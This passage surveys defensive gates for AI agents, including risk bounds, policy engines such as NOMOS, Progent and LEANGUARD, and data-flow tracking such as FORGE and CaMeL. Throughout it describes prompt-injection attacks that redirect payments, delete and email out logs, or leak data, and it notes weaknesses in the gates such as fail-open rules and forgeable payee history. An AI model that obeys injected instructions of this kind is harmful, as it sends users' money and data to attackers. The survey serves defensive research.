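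For example, with two possible results, 4,000 records, 96 pairs and a δ of 5 percent, β is about 0.064. The program would still assign a 3.2 percent chance to a harmful result that never occurred in those records. If a pair has fewer than n records, the program assumes that its worst possible result is certain. The developer must therefore list every result that a call could have, even though the probabilities come from the logs. A missing result breaks the guarantee, just as a missing effect does in the second premise.

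With confidence 1 − δ, the resulting bound covers every agent behind the gate, including one trying to cause harm. A developer can switch models without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

To build a gate, the program starts by permitting every call and removes permissions until the bound falls within the accepted risk. Unlike the computation in supervisory control, this procedure may not find the most permissive gate. The bound can also be far above the true risk. In a grid world where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, one gate had a bound of 7.2 percent and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 percent.

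### A test in a file system

Baheri and Wei also tested the method in a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then make a change in a protected production folder. It could cause harm in two ways. It could give itself write permission in production before it had confirmation and then change or delete something, or it could delete something elsewhere and then send a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent and contained no examples of harm.

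They built several gates from the same logs and tested each against an adversary that looked for a way to cause harm:

| How the gate decides | Share of 96 state–call pairs forbidden | Adversary's chance of causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the frequencies in the logs as exact | 0% | 100% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than ten times | 80.2% | 0% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 8.3% | 0% |
| Uses Baheri and Wei's bound | 4.2% | 0% |

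The gate that used the logged frequencies failed because it assigned zero probability to harm that had not appeared in the log. The count rule was safe, but it also forbade many calls that could not have led to harm. Baheri and Wei's gate forbade only about four pairs, because it classified an unfamiliar call as dangerous only if one of its possible results could lead to harm. The scripted agent succeeded 99 percent of the time behind every gate, so the count rule's extra refusals did not lower its success rate, but they would matter to an agent that approached the task differently.

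Next, Baheri and Wei put seven agents behind their gate. One was the scripted agent, and the others used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the gate, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 percent, depending on the agent. With the gate, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. From these counts alone, the average rate of harm with the gate is below 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence.

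At the less random setting, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 attacks on the largest model. The gate stopped all of them by blocking the deletions, and the model's success rate at its real task stayed at 55.3 percent. At that setting, the gate also raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent, because after a refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden request for write permission and never completed the task.

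These are small, old models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability, but the experiment gave every agent the same short list of tools. A more capable agent with a shell would have many more ways to act, and the developer would have to describe all of them.

### Whether a few facts can replace the history

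The bound also assumes that, given the current state and the proposed call, the earlier history does not affect the chances of what happens next. This is called the Markov assumption, and it fails if the developer omits an important fact from the facts chosen to describe the state.

Baheri and Wei tested whether the results of a call also depended on the state before the current one. With all the facts included, they found no significant dependence in any of the 15 state–call pairs that had enough data. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs showed significant dependence. Only 2 of those 7 did when they also took the previous call into account, because splitting the same data into more groups made dependence harder to detect. The test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

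If the assumption is only approximately true, the developer can increase the bound to compensate. If the history can change the probabilities of a call's results by at most η, measured in the same way as β, this adds at most Tη/2 to the bound over T calls. For the ten calls in the file-system test, an η of 0.01 would add 5 percentage points, which is the entire accepted risk. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured with all the facts included was about 0.08. This is within the range of chance, so it isn't evidence of a violation, but a real difference of that size would add 40 points. The test is therefore too coarse to show that the assumption holds closely enough for a 5 percent limit.

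The assumption is especially doubtful when other people respond to the agent. A fraudster whose first message fails may write a better one, so the same call to read an email could become more dangerous over time. The developer would have to record earlier attempts in the state or allow for the worst reply from the start.

### Predicting what the agent will do

The methods above assume the worst about the agent's choices. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from past runs how a particular agent tends to behave. It uses the agent's current state to estimate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

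One of its examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. In supervisory control, the passage of time is an uncontrollable event, and a gate can't force the agent to return. The backward computation therefore removes every state in which the agent is away and the stove is on, and the gate blocks the agent from leaving until the stove is off. ProbGuard estimates how likely this particular agent is to break the rule, so it can let a reliable agent leave briefly with the stove on.

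Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, now an old model. They compared stopping the agent with adding a warning to its prompt, both at a threshold of 90 percent:

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings kept most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent can ignore a warning because it is only more text in the prompt. In a separate test with a driving simulator, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives at a threshold of 30 percent, but it flagged 75 percent of them at a threshold of 50 percent and all of them at 70 percent.

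ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs, while Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the predictions would require at least 185. More data would improve the predictions for the same agent, but those predictions might not apply after a model update or a prompt injection. In an extreme case from the file-system experiment, Baheri and Wei calculated the risk for the scripted agent alone and correctly found it to be zero, so the resulting gate forbade nothing. When they replaced that agent with an adversary, the adversary caused harm every time.

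## Policy engines that allow or refuse each call

A policy engine, which checks each call and its arguments against written rules and recorded facts, can easily enforce a derived precondition such as the daily transfer limit. But developers usually write their rules directly, or have a language model draft them from a policy document or a user's request, rather than calculating them from a forbidden state. A rule that is stricter than the weakest precondition causes false blocks, and a looser one causes misses.

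### One decision, step by step

AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the data an agent reads. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, follow one of its banking tasks through their policy engine, which is also called NOMOS. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The file contains an instruction, signed with the user's name, to send money to an attacker's account. The agent obeys and proposes a payment, and the engine makes its decision:

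1. It receives the tool's name, send_money, and the arguments: an amount of 50, the attacker's account number and the subject "Spotify Premium".
2. It looks up two recorded facts: which accounts the user has named in the conversation, and which accounts appear in the transaction history.
3. It evaluates the rules for send_money. One of them allows payments only to an account in either group, and the attacker's account is in neither.
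4. It returns an error to the agent in place of the tool's result. The error identifies the rule and explains that the payment did not go through, so the agent can try something else.

No language model is involved in the decision, which takes about 3 microseconds, and the wording of the injected text doesn't affect it. In another attack, the agent tried to leak the user's scheduled payments by writing them in the subject line of a $0 transfer. The engine refused the transfer because of the recipient, without examining the subject line.

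### Rules written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four rules for an airline agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request, so if the agent makes a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool still reports success. With GPT-4o mini, now an old model, 78 percent of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

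The four rules block cancellations of ineligible reservations, baggage changes that break the allowance, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. They raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In one unrepeated test with the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent.

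Nearly all of the gain with GPT-4o mini came from the cancellation rule, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. This rule is close to a weakest precondition. The airline's policy lists the grounds for canceling, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours, so the forbidden state is a canceled reservation for which no ground held. If we reason backward from that state through the cancellation tool, we get the same list of grounds as the condition for allowing the call. The rule about unread records is stricter than a weakest precondition, because an agent can make a correct change to a record it hasn't read. Another of the four rules had a precision of 5 percent, so nearly all its refusals were false blocks.

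Reddy and colleagues also chose to let a call through when a rule's code crashes. This avoids some false blocks, but anyone who can make a rule crash can get a harmful call past it.

Companies used policy engines long before agents existed, mainly to decide which person or program may use which resource. Cedar, Amazon's language for such rules, includes an analyzer that can find vacuous and conflicting rules. Yu and colleagues describe a project by Mondl, Maisel and Brock in which a language model turned agents' instructions into draft Cedar rules, which the analyzer checked. But in *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue that existing policy languages don't suit agents, because an agent's permissions should depend on its current task and on what it learns along the way.

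### Rules for a single task

An agent needs to send email if the user says "email Alice an update", but not if the user asks for a summary of unread messages. A fixed rule for both requests will be too loose for one or too strict for the other. Progent, a policy engine by Shi and colleagues, therefore has a language model write new rules for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker who controls an email or a web page can't influence the initial rules.

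Each rule allows or forbids a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a tool take precedence, and the engine refuses any call that no rule allows. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email about the week's tasks. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the agent needs more tools. The model can propose new rules after each tool result, but by then it has read text that an attacker may have written.

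Progent handles this by comparing the new rules with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks this for all possible arguments. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, so it needs approval. Later the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, and a rule restricting messages to alice takes effect without approval. If an injected instruction then persuades the model to add a rule for forwarding the inbox, the solver identifies another expansion and the user can reject it. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

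Progent's rules start from what the task needs instead of from a forbidden outcome. Compared with a weakest precondition, they refuse more harmless calls that the task doesn't require and allow more harmful calls that resemble the task. The solver can't detect that the rules allow a harmful call, because it compares new rules with old ones and not with a forbidden state. If the first set of rules already allows a harmful call, that call never needs approval.

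With GPT-4o writing the rules and acting as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. In that test, the approver accepted every expansion, so the low rate is evidence that the model wrote good rules, but not that the solver's check helped. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

### Rules compiled from a policy document

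NOMOS turns a company's existing written policy into rules before the agent starts work. A language model reads each clause and chooses a condition from a fixed list and the tools that condition should control. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the results that appear in a majority of the attempts. Ordinary code also checks each draft rule for defects.

The clearest defect was in a rule the model drafted from a store's policy. The policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation by looking up their user ID. The rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up a user ID. Nothing else could authenticate a customer, so the agent could never use any of its tools.

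To repair such rules, NOMOS has a table that lists which tools can make each condition true. If a rule blocks the tools in the set T until condition c is true, and E(c) is the set of tools that can make c true, the repaired rule blocks only

T without E(c).

The store's agent can then use the two lookup tools immediately and everything else after the login.

This repair handles one rule at a time, so two rules can still each block the tool that the other requires. Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS accepts such a pair. The nonblocking test from supervisory control would detect this, but it needs a model of the whole system, whereas NOMOS needs only the list of tools and some small tables.

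Other draft rules required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight's status, or depended on an argument that the tool didn't have. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline drafts and 7 of 53 store drafts because of such defects. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate set of drafts, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 store rules could not work.

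A rule can also function but misstate the policy. One phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model drafted a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. NOMOS found this error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

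Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. They used separate handwritten rules to identify state-changing calls that broke the company's policy. NOMOS reduced violations from 66.3 to 2.6 percent of state-changing calls on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on retail tasks. The airline agent also made fewer changes with NOMOS, 116 instead of 353. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent for the airline and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent for retail, but both differences are within the margin of error.

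The size of the reduction depends partly on how one reads the policy. Many violations were second changes made after the customer had said "yes" once. If a single "yes" covers every change the agent has announced, the violation rates fall to 36.8 and 13.6 percent without the gate and are 2.6 and 5.3 percent with it.

More than half of the remaining retail violations were of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. The gate cannot enforce a clause that the compiler misses, and no check on the finished rules can reveal the omission.

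Some of the compiled rules differ noticeably from the weakest precondition. One clause says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but the policy still lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The same tool handles both kinds of change. If the forbidden state is a basic economy reservation with different flights, working back through the tool gives

the reservation is not basic economy, or the new flights are the same as the old ones.

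NOMOS enforces only the first half, so it wrongly refused several cabin upgrades. A rule for a travel agent was too loose. The policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When one user asked the agent to send an email, the rule let an injected instruction create a calendar event.

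### When the user never names the payee

Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent's automatically written rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both protected the same agent in 288 runs with injected instructions and 48 without:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
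| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The comparison somewhat favors NOMOS. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, and they revised it after seeing it block legitimate tasks. The difference between the two gates in the last column is within the margin of error, because there were only 16 different tasks.

Twelve of the 16 successful attacks against Progent happened in two tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, to pay the bill in a file. Neither request included an account number, so a rule based on the request couldn't restrict the recipient, and Progent allowed payments to the attacker. Progent could tighten the rule after the agent opened the file, but it would then have to take the account number from text that the attacker may have written.

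NOMOS refuses payments to the attacker's account in these tasks because the user hasn't named the account and it isn't in the transaction history. But the account on the genuine bill also appears only in the file, so NOMOS refuses that payment too. The weakest precondition depends on whom the user owes, and neither engine has access to that information.

NOMOS still let some unwanted payments through. One injected instruction asked for a transaction that mentioned the account number of a friend with whom the user had recently shared a pizza. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent money to someone in the transaction history, usually the friend, for a total of $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Four of those payments were for $10,000 each, during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo doesn't count these payments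 as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, so the 0 percent in the table doesn't include them.

Two of NOMOS's rules apply to these payments, and both are too loose. One accepts any recipient in the transaction history. The other requires that the user asked for the change, but its code treats any payment to a known payee as requested. If we instead derived a rule from the forbidden state given earlier for moved funds, it would require an unused approval for that exact payment and so refuse all of these payments. Yu and colleagues agree that NOMOS needs a rule tying each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested one.

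On AgentDojo's other tasks, NOMOS mostly applies a broader version of the recipient rule, which requires the user to have named whatever the agent acts on. With no attacks, the share of tasks completed fell only from 75.0 to 70.0 percent in travel booking, but from 87.5 to 65.0 percent in office work such as email and calendars. In the Slack tasks it fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent, because users often ask for things like a summary of an article that Bob posted. To do this, the agent has to open a link it found by reading, which is also what an injected instruction would make it do.

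### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A rule can avoid some of these problems if it refers to what the agent has already done. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Before the agent starts, nobody knows the recipient or the amount, so a rule that checks each call separately must allow any payment. Sapien's rules describe sequences of calls. For this request, the agent must first list the transactions, and it may then send money only to someone who paid the user last week, and only in the amount of that payment.

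A language model writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Tiffany and colleagues tested them by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the rules allowed any way to reach the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien's rules excluded 93 to 95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a simple list of permitted tools. On the longer tasks of another benchmark, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rules excluded 64.6 percent of attacks and the list excluded 32.4 percent. With the rules, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without them.

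*Trident* (2026) addresses payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. In its main example, an agent has to pay a caterer whose invoice arrives by email. An administrator has written a rule that allows one payment of at most $5,000 and leaves the account blank for the engine to fill in later. The engine takes the account number from the company's vendor records, never from the email. A forged email can still influence which of the company's vendors gets paid, but it can't add a new account.

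The amount is harder to control because only the email states it, so Trident's rule can only cap it. If the caterer is owed $800, someone who alters the email could still make the agent pay $5,000. The rule is looser than the weakest precondition because the company has no trusted record of the right amount.

Permissions that calls use up can behave in surprising ways. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The engine uses the first permission on its list that fits:

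1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

The agent can delete A and then B. Suppose a developer broadens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and nothing left on the list allows the agent to finish this legitimate task by deleting B. But the agent can now delete A twice, once under each permission, even though that is forbidden.

Agenra checks such changes before they take effect. In a test on 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task possible and none of the other 30. An unsafe change can still pass this check if it blocks no task, such as one that lets an agent send a report twice instead of once. Agenra therefore has a separate check that searches a simplified model of the system for forbidden sequences of calls. Of these engines, Agenra comes closest to starting from a forbidden outcome,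 but this second check tests existing rules and doesn't derive new ones.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The rules can require that something happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since. For example, an agent may cancel a flight only after it has looked up the booking. LEANGUARD refuses a call if a fact is missing, which matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose an agent may issue a refund if the order is not under dispute, and the order's record has no entry about disputes. An engine that treats the missing entry as "no dispute" could allow the refund.

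Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD allows a call only if the rules allow it. The proof does not show that the rules match the company's policy, which people and a language model translated into Lean. In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, agents without LEANGUARD executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and agents with it executed none.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the agents in that test had permission only to read data, so their success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The benchmark's phone company tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changing data. On those tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

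LEANGUARD can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search suggests 40 and proves that the rules allow it. The weakest precondition gives the same limit. The search found a correction for 88 of 252 calls that LEANGUARD had refused because of an argument's value. The search ran only after the tests, so no agent received these suggestions.

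Several of these engines count a permission as used when the attempt begins, whether or not it succeeds. This prevents the double payment described earlier, but it can cause a false block. In one of NOMOS's airline tests, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, NOMOS required a new confirmation, and the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. LEANGUARD records whether each attempt succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome, and it never automatically retries an attempt whose outcome is unknown.

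### Facts that an agent or attacker can forge

The fourth premise requires facts that the agent cannot forge. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get a payment allowed by claiming that the user approved it. Yu and colleagues tested this with injected text saying that the user had approved the change and that the payee was known. The agent tried to carry out the attack in 61 of 144 runs, and NOMOS refused every time.

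However, an attacker may be able to change the facts that NOMOS relies on. NOMOS trusts accounts in the transaction history, and anyone who knows the user's account number can add an entry by sending money. A transfer of two cents, like the one in the Bunq test, could make the attacker a known payee. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new transactions, so NOMOS's results don't measure this risk. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy should check the direction and age of past payments or ask the user to confirm. If the rule counted only accounts that the user had paid before, sending the user money would not make the attacker a known payee.

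The engine can also misinterpret accurate information. NOMOS treats a file as named by the user if its ID appears in the user's message. In two runs, the message contained a numbered list, so the agent was able to delete files whose IDs were 1 and 2.

Confirmations are especially easy to misread because people give them in ordinary language. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. It works best when the user approves the action on a separate screen. In the τ²-bench tests, another language model replaced that screen by reading the conversation, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this step.

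Even a number that the agent only copies can be wrong. Databases often give each record a version number that increases with every change, and a gate can refuse a call if the number has changed since the agent read the record. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, no unsafe change got through when the software around the model recorded the old number, but 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe change when the gate used the number in the model's proposal.

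The small model Phi-4-mini often wrote a different version number from the one it had read. Suppose it read version 17 but wrote 18. If another program then made the action unsafe and raised the version to 18, the numbers would match and the gate would allow the call. Models that copied the number correctly caused few such errors, but the software can avoid them entirely by not asking the model for the number.

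### Facts that change before the call runs

A policy engine usually reads the facts, makes its decision and then passes the call to the tool, but the facts can change before the tool runs. In one of the study's examples, an agent tries to publish a dataset that has passed its quality checks. After the engine approves the call, another program finds an error and marks the dataset as failed, but the tool publishes it anyway.

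The study tested this sequence by making the change happen between the check and the write. A gate that checked first and wrote afterward allowed unsafe changes in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as having no gate. The earlier check therefore gives no protection against a change at that moment. In real use, a change would rarely happen then by chance, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this failure occurs.

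The problem disappeared when a single database command checked the condition and made the change, as with the narrow tools described earlier. Each attempt typically took about 0.2 milliseconds.

This solution requires changing the tool, and it covers only facts stored where the change happens. If approvals are in one system and payments in another, somebody can withdraw an approval after the engine has read it. The engines with memory don't solve this either. LEANGUARD reserves part of a budget before a payment starts, so the agent's payments can't together exceed the budget, but a person or another program can still spend from the same account. For the daily transfer limit, either the bank has to enforce the limit as part of each payment, or every payment from the account has to go through the gate, one at a time.

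## Capabilities and data-flow tracking against leaks

To refuse every call through which a secret *may* reach an unapproved recipient, a gate must track which data comes from which secret, because the text of a message often doesn't show this.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose an agent that knows a one-digit door code, 7, sends a stranger the number 7. This may be a leak, or 7 may be a street number that the agent sends to everyone. The message is the same in both cases, but if the code had been 4, the agent would have sent 4 in the first case and still sent 7 in the second.

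Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition called noninterference. In their version, a system is secure if deleting every command from users with access to secrets would change nothing that other users observe. For a password, the corresponding test is:

for any two runs that differ only in the secret, outsiders observe the same thing.

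A gate can't check this directly, because the test compares several runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a condition a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs.

Language models make the comparison harder because their output is partly random. Requiring only that the same outputs be *possible* whatever the secret is would be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It meets this requirement because 0 and 1 are both always possible. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two times in three. A new version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it every time, even though the old version could have produced the same outputs.

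### A secret the agent never receives

The simplest way to make the two runs identical is to keep the secret away from the agent. Suppose an agent has to query a customer database that requires a password. The developer gives the password to a separate trusted program, called a credential broker, and gives the agent only a handle, which refers to the database but contains no part of the password. The agent sends the broker the handle and a query. The broker adds the password, forwards the query to the database and returns the answer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE that can do this for web requests by inserting the credential on the server side.

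The condition on the broker follows by working backward. The forbidden state is that something the agent sends depends on the password s. The agent can compute its messages only from what it has received, so it is enough that nothing it receives depends on s. That is true at the start. If reply(s, q) is what the broker returns for a query q, it stays true after each call as long as

reply(s, q) = reply(s′, q) for any two working passwords s and s′.

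By induction, the agent sends the same messages with either password, provided the model's random choices are the same. This property is noninterference itself, not a stricter condition used in its place, and the developer gets it without tracking any data.

To meet this condition, the broker must send the password only to the database. If the agent could choose the address, an injected instruction could make the broker send the password to an attacker. The broker must also remove the password from replies, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. Finally, the agent must have no access to the broker's files or memory.

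A broker can't protect data that the agent has to read, such as the customer records. It also doesn't stop the agent from misusing the database.

### Access lists, tokens and capabilities

The handle in this example works as a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Most systems instead use access-control lists, which record who may use each resource, or API tokens, strings that a service accepts as proof of permission.

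| | How the agent chooses a resource | When the call succeeds | What someone gains by copying the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control list | By name | The resource's list includes the agent | Nothing |
| API token | By name, with the token attached | The token covers that resource | Every right the token carries |
| Capability | By the reference itself | The agent holds the reference | Nothing |

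A token resembles a capability because whoever holds it can use it, but a model can leak a token by writing it into an email. A handle in a model's output is also text, so it can leak the same way. The software therefore has to keep its own list of the handles it gave each agent and refuse any others, so that an outsider can't use a copied handle.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates what access lists miss with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

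The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. This user would have had no capability for the billing file, so couldn't have supplied one.

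An agent can be a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier's email, and the email asks for a copy of payroll.xlsx. The supplier isn't allowed to read that file, but the agent is, because it works for the user. The file server checks the agent's rights and releases the file, so the agent has used its own authority for the supplier's purpose. If the agent instead started the task with a capability for the supplier's folder only, it couldn't open payroll.xlsx, because the email would provide the file's name but not a capability for it.

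This solution is less complete for an agent than for a compiler. A programmer fixes in advance which capability the compiler uses for each output, but a language model selects one anew at every call, and everything it has read can influence the selection. If a task requires both the payroll and the supplier's email, the agent holds both capabilities, and an injected instruction can cause it to combine them.

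### Labels on data

When the agent has to read a secret, the software can label the data and check the labels at every tool that sends something out. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. A value computed from x and y may go only to people who may read both:

R(value computed from x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

The derived precondition for sending a value v to a recipient r is r ∈ R(v), where R(v) is the set of people allowed to read v. If Ann and Bob may read the payroll, and Ann and the supplier may read the price list, a summary of both may go only to Ann, because only she may read both.

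This is a condition on a single run, so a gate can check it. It is stricter than noninterference, because a value can come from a secret without revealing anything about it. For ordinary code, the extra strictness may matter little. But nobody can tell which parts of its prompt a language model used to write a sentence, so a cautious system has to treat the sentence as derived from all of them. Once the agent has read the payroll, the system would refuse even an email to the supplier that said only "Thank you". The calendar agent's "another engagement" was blocked for a similar reason.

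FORGE keeps a more detailed record. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to every later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database query language in which a rule can refer to itself. In words, one set of rules is:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
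- The gate refuses any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document. The document contains an instruction to send out internal data, so the agent opens a confidential file and tries to email an outsider. Arrows lead to that email from both the document and the file, so FORGE refuses to send it. The rules would allow an external email based on the vendor's document alone. They would also allow the agent to send a confidential file to the wrong customer by mistake, if no untrusted text had influenced that action. Preventing that leak requires a rule about recipients.

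Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o, now an old model. The label policy, taken from a system called FIDES, refuses any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. In all four configurations, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

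| Gate | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally safe, but under the label policy, the agent failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successful were calls that FORGE had blocked. Excluding these, the attack success rates were 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The successful attacks all worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test, so an answer to the user can also be an outgoing channel.

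FORGE's guarantee depends on every consequential action passing through the gate and on the graph being complete. FORGE can miss a violation if the graph lacks an arrow, and it can wrongly block an action if the graph has an unnecessary one. Arrows that run through shared memory are easy to leave out. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people in separate conversations but with one common memory. What one person tells the agent can reach another through that memory, even though neither conversation refers to the other.

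### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

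In the main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The plan might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = isolated_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name    = isolated_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
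```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and stores each result in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The isolated model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. An injected instruction can change these values, but it can't add a line to the plan.
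4. The interpreter labels every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe, the labels record the value's sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels on the arguments. If Bob's address is not one that the policy trusts, the software can ask the user to approve the email.

Willison's earlier design lacked the last two steps. Someone who could edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the correct plan would then send them the document. CaMeL's labels catch this, although they might not catch a changed document name if Bob is allowed to read both documents. CaMeL's developers call these labels "capabilities", but they describe data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense gives its holder the right to use something.

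In later tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL has been very safe but rather restrictive. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw's own gate. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The agents completed 13 to 17 tasks when CaMeL used only the separation between the two models, and 4 to 6 when it also enforced policies on the labels, so most of the loss on these tasks came from the policies. NOMOS also had trouble with these tasks.

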